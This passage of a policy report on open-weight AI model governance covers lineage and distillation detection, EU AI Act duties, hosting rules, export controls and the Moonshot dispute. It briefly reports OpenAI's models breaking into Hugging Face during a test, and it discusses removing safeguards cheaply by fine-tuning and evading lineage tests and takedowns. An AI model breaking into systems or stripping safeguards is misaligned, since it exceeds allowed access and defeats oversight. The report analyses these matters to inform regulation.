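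| Bin Adil and Aamir, sampled weights | 15 public models, most with about 7 billion weights | Right parent for all 13 scored models, no false match in 107 comparisons |

These benchmarks are small, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is hundreds of times larger than the models in them. Thakur and Khoury also tested public models with the same structure as the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2. Three known descendants scored 0.995, 0.996 and 0.336, while seven unrelated models scored 0.0004 or less. The lowest-scoring descendant, CodeLlama, had a lot of further training, which suggests that heavy retraining gradually hides a model's origin.

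The answer-based test depends heavily on its control models. With only four controls, chosen at random, its precision fell to 55% on one benchmark and below 10% on the other, which included specialised models. Two unrelated coding models can look like parent and child if the controls contain no other coding model. Asking more questions raises recall, but the test also starts to pick up weak similarities unrelated to ancestry. Nikolić and colleagues did not test it against anyone trying to evade it.

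A determined copier could exploit gaps in the weight-based tests. Thakur and Khoury's test can compare only models with the same number of layers and the same width, and its score does not show which of two related models came first. In one experiment on small networks, an attacker could lower the score to the threshold for unrelated models while losing 1.5% in performance, but getting reliably below it meant losing 12%. modelDNA found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had added layers to an existing model. So a negative result is weak evidence that a model is original.

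### Why most flags in a large scan are wrong

A positive result can be weak evidence too, depending on how many of the tested models are really derived. Suppose a regulator scans 100,000 models for descendants of the Beijing model, and 1,000 of them are descendants. A test that detects 85% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models would flag 850 descendants and 990 unrelated models, so more than half of the flagged models would be unrelated.

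| | Derived from the Beijing model | Not derived from it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 850 | 990 | 1,840 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 98,010 | 98,160 |

About 54% of the flags are wrong because, although the test makes few mistakes per model, it examines 99 unrelated models for every derived one. For the same reason, a precision of 90–95% in a benchmark is a poor guide to precision in a scan of a whole hub. In the larger of Nikolić and colleagues' two benchmarks, 383 of the 531 models were derived from others.

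A flag is more likely to be correct if the regulator tests only models that already look suspicious. If it tested 2,000 such models and half of them were derived, the same test would give 850 correct flags and 10 wrong ones. Nikolić and colleagues saw a similar effect, with precision close to 100% when they tested a model against one parent they already suspected.

A second test on the 1,840 flagged models would also help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 720 correct flags and 10 wrong ones would remain. Two answer-based tests would probably share some mistakes, because unrelated medical models may give similar answers. A weight-based test would therefore be a better follow-up to an answer-based one.

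The 1% false-alarm rate is a guess, and none of the benchmarks is large enough to confirm it. modelDNA made no mistakes in 107 comparisons, but a test with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 3% would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. At 3%, the scan would produce 2,970 wrong flags. Thakur and Khoury set their threshold at the highest score among known unrelated models, but they had only seven of those, which guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most one in eight. The wide gap between the scores suggests that the real rate is much lower, but a defendant's lawyer could reasonably ask for proof of that.

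A flag can therefore justify a request for training records, but it should not be enough for a fine or a takedown. A developer that trained its own model should have logs, intermediate versions and computing bills. Thakur and Khoury describe their score as "not a legal determination" and want it combined with records and human review. Building on another model is also usually lawful, since most open licences allow it. Any offence is more likely to be a false statement about the model's origin, or a failure to include licence terms and notices, which is common in downstream models.

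Investigators should also publish the scores of unrelated models next to the suspected model's. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. People argued about the number for days until they could compare it with the usual range for unrelated pairs, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied the claim, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis. Open weights make independent checks easier than in most cross-border disputes, because a court in Lisbon and a ministry in Beijing can download the same two files and run the same program.

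### When a model learns from another model's answers

Weight-based tests do not detect distillation, because the new model, called the student, learns only from another model's answers and inherits none of its weights. In Thakur and Khoury's experiments, distilled students scored 0.002 on average, close to the 0.003 for independently trained models. A test that compares answers might detect the resemblance, but it could not easily distinguish a distilled student from a fine-tuned copy.

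One kind of evidence is a watermark, a statistical pattern that a company hides in its model's text using a secret key. Another model trained on that text picks up a trace of the pattern. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar et al., 2026) describes a test, developed at Meta, that compares a suspect model's answers with text marked with the company's real key and with text marked with decoy keys. If the answers resemble the real key's text more closely than they resemble the text from nearly all the decoy keys, the suspect model probably learned from that company's model.

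In a trial on 1,200 students distilled from one teacher on mathematics problems, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the test caught 79% of students when the watermark depended on a single token of context and 45% when it depended on three. The best earlier method caught 29% and 1.3% in the same two cases. In a scan of 100,000 models that included 1,000 real students, the single-token version would give 790 correct flags and 99 wrong ones. The low false-alarm rate makes such a scan usable. Compressing the student did not remove the trace, but more training on unmarked text can weaken it. The company must also have watermarked its text before the copying began. Anthropic has done so for Claude models released since August 2026, according to Chang and colleagues.

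Another kind of evidence is the teacher's own records. Companies that sell access through an API can often see which accounts asked which questions. Google and Anthropic both reported a sharp rise in unauthorised distillation in February 2026. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, test whether a suspect model predicts the teacher's recorded reasoning unusually well. They trained 50 models on the teacher's reasoning and 50 on ordinary reference answers to learn what each kind looks like. The test identified every distilled suspect, even those trained on paraphrases of the teacher's text.

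The study used one small teacher and one small base model, and 50 comparison models cannot establish a false-alarm rate below about 2%. The method also assumes that the logs belong to the suspect model's maker and that the investigator can imitate how that model was trained. Account names, payment details and internal messages may therefore persuade a court more than the statistics do.

Both kinds of evidence work only when the teacher is a closed model. Someone who distils the Beijing model can run it on their own machines, so the developer has no logs, and they can switch off any watermark that the software adds. The licence will usually allow the distillation. A regulator who needs to know about it, for instance to learn why a small model is unexpectedly good at hacking, would mostly depend on what the student's maker wrote in the bill of materials.

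## Dividing duties among those who modify and deploy a model

Tracing the clinics' model back to Beijing does not settle who is responsible for it. The Beijing developer did nearly all the training, the start-up in São Paulo made the last changes, and the clinics in Lisbon decide what patients use it for. The EU has the most detailed rules for dividing duties among them, with one set covering changes to a model and another covering the products people build with it.

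### The one-third rule

A modified model can count as a new one under the AI Act, but the Act does not specify when the modifier takes on a provider's duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses training compute as the indicator of such a change, so a modifier normally counts as a provider if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

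Suppose the Beijing model took 3×10^25 FLOP to train, so the threshold is a third of that, or 10^25 FLOP. If the start-up used 2×10^23 FLOP to train it further on medical texts, it used 2% of the threshold amount and does not become a provider.

The line depends on the original model because the same training data takes more compute on a larger model. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. If the Beijing model has 100 billion weights, its 3×10^25 FLOP correspond to about 50 trillion tokens, and the start-up's 2×10^23 to about 330 billion. To cross the line, the start-up would need about 17 trillion tokens, a third of what the developer used. An earlier draft was much stricter, with a fixed line of about 3×10^21 FLOP, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The start-up used more than sixty times that amount.

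A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the new data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified one does too, and its modifier takes on the full set of safety duties. If the start-up crossed the threshold with the 3×10^25 model, it would go from having no provider duties to having the heaviest ones.

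Modifiers do not always know how much compute the original model took. If they cannot be expected to know and cannot estimate it, the line becomes a third of a legal threshold, which is 3.3×10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 if it does not. For the 3×10^25 model, the start-up stays below the line either way. If it had instead modified a smaller model that took 8×10^24 FLOP, the true line would be 2.7×10^24, about 80 times the substitute line of 3.3×10^22. The start-up's 2×10^23 would be well below the true line but six times the substitute, so its duties could depend on whether the Beijing developer had published the model's training compute, which an open-source developer below the systemic-risk threshold does not have to do.

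### Cheap changes and costly ones

Compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's risks. Suppose somebody removes the Beijing model's safeguards by training it on a thousand harmful requests with helpful answers, each about 1,000 tokens long. That takes about 6×10^17 FLOP, roughly 17 million times less than the line. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens of ordinary Portuguese text would cross the line, but the result might be no more dangerous than the original. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, expects compute to become a worse proxy for risk as fine-tuning, distillation and small specialised models improve.

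The Commission's reasoning partly answers this objection. The Commission shifts duties to the modifier above one third because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect systemic risk. This implies that the provider must account for smaller changes, including the removal of safeguards. That makes sense, because almost anyone can remove safeguards and the provider can test its model without them before release. But providers of models below the systemic-risk threshold have no duty to assess such risks, so nobody has that duty for those models.

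Other cheap changes are harder to anticipate. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues know of no way to bound how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon (*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, 2025, a study for the Commission's research centre). *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists the option of requiring the original developer to say when a modification is likely to go beyond its safety margin, which would need such a method. Other options it lists, such as monitoring modifications and revoking access, work only if the developer hosts the model.

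The one-third rule also seems to leave a gap when several companies train the same model. If a modifier added 2.5×10^24 FLOP to the 8×10^24 FLOP model, it would stay just below the one-third limit, but the total would be 1.05×10^25 FLOP, above the threshold for systemic risk. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reads the Act as counting fine-tuning towards that threshold, but it is unclear whether either company would have to notify the Commission.

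### Testing behaviour, purpose or safeguards instead

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe how to measure the change itself. A tester gives the original and modified models the same tests and compares either their scores for each ability or their answers to individual questions. With open weights, anyone can do this. In an example from *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), fine-tuning cut the rate at which a model recommended urgent care from 29.0% to 10.8%. The clinics would want to know about such a change, which a general knowledge test could easily miss. But somebody has to choose the tests and decide how much change is too much. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold because they see that as a policy decision. Full testing also costs more than counting FLOP.

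A regime could also assign duties by purpose, as Article 25 of the AI Act already does for AI systems. Anyone who gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even without any technical change. High-risk uses include recruitment, education, critical infrastructure and safety-related parts of regulated products. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that clearly becomes a provider when it uses prompts to turn a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants.

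It is less clear what happens if personnel staff use the company's general assistant to summarise CVs and then rank the candidates themselves. Schnurr warns that a low bar would turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, whose members include Apple and Microsoft, but the difficulty is real. The Commission was still working on guidelines in June. A purpose test also does not cover somebody who publishes a model with its safeguards removed and states no purpose.

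Regulators could also decide that removing safeguards is enough by itself to make someone a provider. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) summarises a proposal by Hacker and Holweg under which jailbreaking and similar interventions count as substantial modifications, while system prompts and minor fine-tuning do not. But ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident, so the start-up could become a provider without knowing it. Safety researchers also remove safeguards to test models, and some developers publish models that never had any.

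The four tests give different answers for three modifiers:

| Test | Start-up's medical model | Copy with safeguards removed | Recruiting tool built with prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a third of the training compute | No | No | No |
| Changed behaviour | If its answers change enough | Probably | No, the model itself is unchanged |
| High-risk purpose | If the start-up offers it for patient care | No | Yes |
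| Removed safeguards | If the training weakened them | Yes | No |

A workable regime could keep the one-third rule for documentation, because it is easy to apply and spares small modifiers, and leave a model's intended use to product rules. Treating everyone who removes safeguards as a provider would achieve little, since most of them can stay anonymous. A more useful rule would require every business that publishes a modified model to state whether it tested the safeguards after the change, so that deployers could avoid choosing an unprotected model by mistake.

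### Running a model without a supplier

The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* treats the provider of a model and the provider of a system as separate roles. The start-up is below the one-third threshold and publishes only weights, so it may have neither role, even though it trained the model on medicine. Most of the duties then fall on the clinics.

The clinics built the advice app and run it under their own name, so they are probably both its provider and its deployer. An app that interprets symptoms may be a medical device, and it is high-risk if device rules require an outside assessment. Under the 2026 amendments, the high-risk duties apply to regulated products of this kind from 2 August 2028. They apply to listed purposes such as recruitment from 2 December 2027, a date AKOS also gives.

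As providers of a high-risk system, the clinics must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, build in automatic logging, meet standards of accuracy and security, monitor the app in use, and report serious incidents. As deployers, they must have competent staff oversee the app and keep its logs for at least six months. The software around the model has to do the logging, because a file of weights cannot record anything.

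By running the model themselves, the clinics also take on work that a hosting company would otherwise do. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, lists access controls, maintenance, monitoring of use, content filters, fixing security flaws, and complying with privacy and breach-notification rules. The clinics may also have nobody to compensate them if the model gives harmful or discriminatory answers. But no supplier can replace the model without asking them. Schnurr illustrates why that matters with a hospital where one system's risk scores feed into two others. A routine update to the first can make the others less reliable, even though nobody has changed them.

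The hardest duty for the clinics to meet is in Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the suppliers will give. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. So the clinics apparently need agreements with companies in Beijing and São Paulo that may not know the clinics exist. This is hard to reconcile with the open-source exemption that spares developers of smaller models from preparing such information.

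In interviews for *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, companies working on high-risk systems already reported trouble getting compliance information, particularly about open-source models. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, but these help only if somebody is willing to sign. For open-weight models, it would be better to let public documentation replace the agreement, as long as it contains what the system's provider needs. Until then, the clinics can buy support from the developer, use a hosting company that offers a contract, or do the missing tests themselves.

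### What model cards leave out

In an August 2026 position paper, Chae and colleagues argue that current model cards contain too little safety information for the next user. Of the 500 models they studied, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had some safety content, but only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. Popular models were no better documented than others, and the amount of safety content depended mostly on which company made the model.

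The 75.2% figure is probably too high, because the team searched the cards for keywords, some of them very common. The word "capabilities" counts towards the category for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, and "availability" counts as information security. A card that mentions a model's language capabilities could therefore be counted as discussing chemical, biological or nuclear dangers. The likely overcount strengthens the complaint about cards, but keyword counts can't show whether the information in a card is useful. Chae and colleagues also do not settle whether better documentation reduces misuse.

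Their proposed safety card asks for:

- the model's identity, size, training compute, access to tools, and intended and discouraged uses,
- the parent model, any merging, and any other model that supplied training data or feedback,
- how the developer trained the model to behave safely, and whether people or another AI judged its answers,
- how it responded to harmful requests, including role-play, gradual escalation and attempts to bypass its safeguards,
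- how much effort it takes to remove the safeguards,
- known failures, and what nobody has tested.

Benchmark scores are optional. The card applies to only one release, and anyone who modifies the model must update or replace the card. This would help the clinics, because the template includes a section on medical advice and the start-up could not simply copy the Beijing developer's answers.

The main objection is that developers can leave out unfavorable information, as providers can in their own attestations. Chae and colleagues accept this and suggest outside audits and checks by platforms. The template also has only three bands for training compute, the lowest being anything under 10^25 FLOP, so a modifier cannot calculate a third of the original model's compute. It identifies a model by name and version, which anybody can reuse, so it should also include the model's hash.

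### What has to travel with a model

The one-page form described earlier is mainly for authorities. Modifiers and deployers need some of the same facts, and a few others:

| Information | Who needs it | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of this version and its parent | Everyone | Knowing which tests and warnings apply |
| Compute used for the original and for each later change | Modifiers | The one-third rule |
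| Whether the original has systemic risk | Modifiers | The substitute line, and the duties above it |
| Summary of training data, including later additions | Modifiers and makers of products | Training summaries and data checks |
| Test results for this version, with and without safeguards | Makers of products | Risk management, accuracy and security |
| Known failures and unsuitable uses | Makers of products and deployers | Instructions and human oversight |
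| Licence text and notices | Anyone who shares the model | Permission to use and pass on the model |
| A contact, and a page that announces faults and corrections | Makers of products and deployers | Monitoring and incident reports |

Of these items, an exempt open-source provider in the EU already publishes the training summary and the information on usage and limitations, but it does not have to publish the compute figure or any safety tests. If the exemption also required the compute figure, the provider would have to add only one line, and modifiers would not have to rely on the much lower substitute.

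Anyone who modifies the model should add an entry and leave the earlier ones in place. The start-up would add its 2×10^23 FLOP. If it had not repeated the safety tests, it should say so, because the clinics would then have to run them before any patient used the app.

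## Duties on hosting sites and computing providers

Once a model is public, a regulator can do little through its developer or its users. The sites that store models and the companies that rent out machines to run them are easier to reach, because there are few large ones and they have offices and customers to lose. By 2025 one site, Hugging Face, held more than two million public models, according to Gomes (2026) in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Gomes also cites a count that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs.

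Large models are harder to run than to store. The files of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. A connection of 100 megabits per second would download them in about 35 hours, but the weights alone would fill 20 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Many people can therefore keep a copy of such a model, but few can run it without renting machines. People can both store and run small models on a laptop.

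### Where export controls can still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after a developer has published a model's weights, but only at chokepoints that many users have to pass through and that the government can supervise. American controls exclude published material, so they don't cover the weights file itself. They still cover the advanced chips that run the largest models, unpublished technical help, and goods or technology sent to companies on the Commerce Department's restricted list.

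The department tightened its control of chips on 19 November 2026. Anyone exporting advanced chips now needs a permit if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides computing above a set threshold to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of computing power. Nvidia's H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, those chips would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. A Chinese company just under the threshold could not train a leading model in a useful time, but it could run dozens of copies of Kimi K3 for customers.

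The rule attaches the condition to the chips, which are plainly goods, so it avoids the dispute over whether remote access is an export. It also covers later changes of use, so a data centre in Malaysia that bought chips for local customers may need a permit before it rents them to a Chinese company. Data centres that already had Chinese customers have 90 days to get a permit.

BIS (2026), the bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The same sources expect the rule to delay Z.ai's next flagship model.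 These forecasts were made a week after the rule took effect and concern models that have not been published yet. The rule does not affect models that people have already downloaded.

The rule affects some users of open models outside China. Exporters now need a permit to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the buyer is an American company. A start-up in São Paulo could still rent machines from an American cloud company, but a Brazilian cloud company would find it harder to buy the chips. The rule also formally deleted 4E091, the unenforced control on the weights of closed models.

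### Five duties, from light to heavy

A government could give hosts and computing providers any of these duties. The burden grows from top to bottom.

| Duty | What it can stop | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Show each model's licence and origin | Careful companies using an unsuitable model by mistake | Uploaders leave fields blank or enter false information |
| Take a model down after a notice | Casual users finding a harmful model | Mirrors, direct file sharing, a new upload under another name |
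| Block visitors from a country | Most ordinary downloads there | A connection through another country, or a copy from somebody abroad |
| Check who customers are | Large-scale use by known bad actors | Front companies, foreign providers, small models on personal machines |
| Refuse listed developers | The developer's official page and paid services | Somebody else uploads the same files |

The first duty is light enough for every large host. A site could ask each uploader for the licence, the parent model and a signature, and show "not stated" for anything the uploader leaves out. It could also include the licence file in every download automatically, which would prevent much of the loss of licence terms that audits have found. It shouldn't have to verify each claim, because tests of a model's lineage make too many mistakes to use across a whole site.

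The EU's Digital Services Act already requires every hosting service to accept notices of illegal content, and a host that ignores a clear notice can become liable for the content. This rule is easy to apply to a model built to make child abuse images but much harder to apply to a general model that somebody might misuse, because the host would have to judge that model's dangers itself. A workable duty would require a host to act on a decision by a named authority, tell the uploader why, and allow an appeal.

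The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes removing models from sites like Hugging Face as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated people can still find copies elsewhere. In May 2025 the image-model site Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, banned models made to imitate real people, and by July people had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Hosts could share the fingerprints of removed files, but uploaders could avoid detection by changing a single weight. Takedown therefore works best when the main sites act together and the model appeals mostly to people who won't look very hard for copies.

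### Blocking countries and checking customers

Civitai also blocked visitors from the UK in July 2025 rather than comply with the country's Online Safety Act. Blocking shuts out hospitals as well as criminals, and criminals have more reason to get around it by connecting through another country. Blocking can still help a provider legally. If the Beijing developer had its host refuse European visitors and excluded the EU in its licence, it would have a stronger claim that it had not placed the model on the EU market.

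Code hosts have some experience of varying their services by country. In 2019 GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with US sanctions. Users there lost access to private projects and paid features but could still reach public code. Some people complained that GitHub had locked them out because of an old visit or a family connection. In January 2021 GitHub announced that it had a US Treasury permit to offer its full service in Iran. The case suggests that a host can cut off an account's private and paid services while keeping published files available, though it will misjudge some customers.

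Customer checks are more practical for computing providers than for download sites. A download site would have to identify millions of visitors, whereas a cloud company already has a contract and payment details for anyone who rents hundreds of GPUs. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report foreigners training large models, but the proposal never took effect.

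How much a check reveals depends on what the company sells. A company that rents out bare machines knows who pays and how many chips they use, but usually not which model is running. It cannot check if the customer uses the kind of encrypted memory that protects secret safety tests. A company that runs an open model itself and sells access to it can see every request, so it could screen for attacks much as closed providers do. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that earn high revenue from reselling the model as a service to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, so Moonshot can probably identify its largest resellers.

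A company that runs a model can restrict how people use it. Anthropic reported in October that new defences had cut the reasoning text available for distillation by 90 to 99%, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). Anthropic asked cloud platforms and other AI companies to adopt similar defences, because otherwise the copying would move to the companies with the weakest defences. The same would happen if only American hosts screened requests to Kimi K3, since a customer could switch to a host in another country that runs the identical model.

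### Refusing listed developers

US sanctions can forbid Americans to deal with a company at all, while the Commerce Department's Entity List mainly limits what people may send to a listed company, according to ComplexDiscovery. The department put Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, on the Entity List in January 2025, and the company has kept publishing its GLM models on Hugging Face since then. Sanctions would restrict an American host much more, because storing files for a sanctioned company could count as providing it a service.

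In October 2024, a leader of the open-source operating system Linux removed about a dozen people with Russian email addresses or employers from its list of maintainers, who review changes to each part of the system. The leader cited "compliance requirements", and a senior developer later passed on the lawyers' advice that people working for companies under US sanctions could not stay on the list. No court reviewed the decision. The removed maintainers' code stayed in Linux, and anyone in Russia could still download, use and change the system. A similar rule for AI would keep a sanctioned company's engineers out of joint projects but leave them access to anything public.

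In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that mixes cryptocurrency payments so that outsiders cannot trace them. North Korean hackers had used the program, and the sanctions covered its addresses on the Ethereum network. GitHub took down the code and suspended developers' accounts. A month later the Treasury explained that Americans could still copy, discuss and publish the code, and GitHub restored it.

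In November 2024, the Fifth Circuit appeals court ruled for six users who had challenged US sanctions on Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency-mixing program, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The emergency-powers law behind the sanctions lets the President block foreign "property". The court held that the parts of the program that nobody could change or switch off were not property, since nobody could own them or keep others from using them. It also noted that these parts had kept working despite the sanctions. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. In August 2025, however, a New York jury convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on the charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions.

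Published weights resemble those unchangeable programs because the developer cannot recall them. But a developer may hold rights in its weights in some countries, and a company such as Moonshot has property, including its brand, bank accounts and paid service. The ruling therefore offers little protection to the company and somewhat more to people who use copies of its model. The same law also exempts "informational materials", which is another obstacle to sanctions. Two federal courts relied on that exemption in 2020 when they stopped President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. No court has decided whether weights qualify.

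Congress can avoid these limits by passing a new law, as it did for TikTok in 2024. That act fines app stores and hosting companies for distributing an app that a foreign adversary controls. The Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, and American app stores removed TikTok for several weeks, although the app still worked for people who had already installed it. A similar law for Chinese models is possible, but the Court accepted the TikTok law mainly because the app collected data on Americans. A model running on a company's own server need not send any data to China, so the government would need another justification, perhaps evidence of hidden behaviour in the weights.

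### The accusations against Moonshot

These questions became urgent in July 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and independent testers placed it close to the best American closed models. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable and of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies whose distillation amounted to theft.

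Moonshot had denied distillation the day before and credited its own design. According to ComplexDiscovery, several AI researchers doubted that copying on that scale was possible in the short time between Fable 5's release and K3's completion. The June order to Anthropic gives their doubt some weight, because it led the company to switch Fable 5 off for everyone during part of that time. Stan's *White House* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive also disagreed with the accusations, though Nvidia has an interest in avoiding tighter chip rules. The government has not published evidence that outsiders could check.

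Companies reacted quickly. Nearly 200 start-ups wrote to President Trump on 22 July, arguing that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would raise their costs and entrench a few American suppliers. Two days later Nvidia released *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter from 25 companies and organisations that opposed "premature restrictions". The number of signatories roughly doubled within a day and reached 77 by 28 July. It had passed 230 by 3 September, according to Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026). Many signatories sell the hardware or services that open models need, so the number is better evidence of commercial support than of agreement among experts about safety.

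The letter argues that open weights increase competition and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. It asks the government for targeted legal measures against unlawful distillation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He disputed that openness reliably helps defenders more than attackers, and asked for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

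An incident that same month supported the defenders' side. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, Hugging Face analysed the attack with a Chinese open model because leading American closed models refused to process the data. This is a good reason to keep capable models available to security teams, but a weaker reason to have no rules for hosts, since a security team could pass a customer check.

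The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argued for limits in a joint report on 20 November. The report compares Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and the government later paid billions to remove it. The report also finds that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, often in ways that are hard to track, and that ordinary tests may miss security differences.

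The comparison with Huawei is only partly right. A telecom network depends on its supplier for repairs and updates, but a downloaded model keeps working if its maker disappears or turns hostile. Sharma is concerned about the paid services around the free weights, where dependence could develop. The security concern is stronger, because a hidden backdoor would come with the file. It is a reason to test models and record where they run, which are lighter measures than a ban.

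Opponents of limits doubt that a ban would achieve much. In *Model Panic*, the R Street Institute asks whether restricting one supplier controls the capability itself or only who can get it easily. Brookings, like Hedlin, argues in *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) that penalising open models at home would give other countries the lead. A ban would still deter casual users of large models, but few people who want a small one.

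### What Washington has enacted

By mid-October, according to Zhou, the government had neither banned Chinese open-weight models from the commercial market nor put any company on the Entity List over distillation. The measures in force mostly limit what the government buys or which chips Chinese companies can use.

| Measure | Status | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contracting ban on listed Chinese firms, including Alibaba and Baidu | In force since 30 June 2026 | The Defense Department and its contractors |
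| Ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies | Announced in October 2026 | Federal agencies |
| Permit rule for remote computing | In force since 19 November 2026 | Chip exporters and data centres |
| Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | Passed in committee, not law by mid-October | The Defense Department |
| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced on 1 October 2026 | Federal agencies and their software suppliers |
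| Executive order making American firms liable for hosting Chinese models | A reported plan in September | Hosts |
| Sanctions on Moonshot | Threatened in July | Anyone dealing with Moonshot |

The defence contracting ban comes from a Pentagon list that grew to 188 companies in June (Tech Times, *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30*, 2026). Alibaba denied having military ties and threatened to sue. The House had passed its version of the defence bill by 15 October, and the Senate's had cleared the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

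Purchasing bans can also influence private companies. The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that experts expect the ban to affect which models software firms and cloud providers choose. The FIREWALL bill would have a stronger effect because it covers products built on a restricted model. A company with one federal customer might drop Chinese models everywhere rather than maintain two versions of its software.

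Section 1651 would be hard to apply as written. It covers models "substantially derived" from those of ten named companies, including through distillation. The start-up's medical model would fall under it if the Beijing model it was built on came from one of those companies, and a weight-based lineage test could show that. For a distilled model, the Pentagon would depend largely on what the supplier disclosed.

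### Checks built into chips

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, would rather put safeguards into the machines than limit the release of models. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and unmonitored local copies, and hurt countries that cannot train their own models. As evidence, Gomes cites an American prosecution over at least $160 million of smuggled Nvidia chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff used forbidden AI tools. Neither concerns restrictions on open models. The re-uploaded Civitai models are closer evidence, but they moved to another large, public site.

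The best-known design is FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. It would put an AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks how people use it. The chips could then prove a general fact, such as that a training run stayed under a given amount of compute, without revealing the model or data. Several governments could jointly control the rules. Gomes proposes starting with these:

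- Chips sign a record of every training run above a set size.
- Models above a higher threshold, roughly today's leading ones, run only as registered copies on machines that can attest to them.
- Chips check in at regular intervals and lose some of their abilities if they fail to do so.

Regulators could use the record of training runs to check a provider's own figure for compute. The record would not reveal the removal of safeguards, because eight H100s could do the extra training needed to remove them from a model with 100 billion weights in about three minutes, using far less compute than any sensible reporting threshold.

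Gomes says the starting rules would not restrict how people deploy models, but the second one clearly would. A file that anyone may download and copy can't also be tied to registered machines, so the rule would end open release as it exists today for the strongest models.

None of this is ready for general use. The full design needs new chips, and existing chips will keep working for years without it. Most secure environments still run on ordinary processors, and in one comparison that Gomes cites, GPUs ran DeepSeek models about 12 times as fast on average. Prototypes on protected GPUs are still limited to small models. Gomes thinks persuading chip makers will be harder than the engineering. Nvidia designs most of the relevant chips and TSMC makes them, so those two companies could do much of what is needed, but Chinese developers could turn to Huawei's chips, which would be subject to whatever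 rules Beijing chose.

Cloud companies could now sign a statement of the most compute each customer could have used. They already record how many chips each customer rents and for how long, and multiplying the two by the chips' top speed gives that figure. The statement would help a regulator check whether a model could have passed 10^25 FLOP, without anyone seeing the weights. One company's statement would be incomplete if a developer used several cloud companies, and a developer with its own data centre would have no outside company to sign one.

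## Resolving conflicts between national rules

A developer in Beijing that posts a model on an American site and wants customers in Europe is subject to the rules of at least three governments. Whether it can follow them all depends more on how the rules conflict than on how many there are.

### Three kinds of conflict

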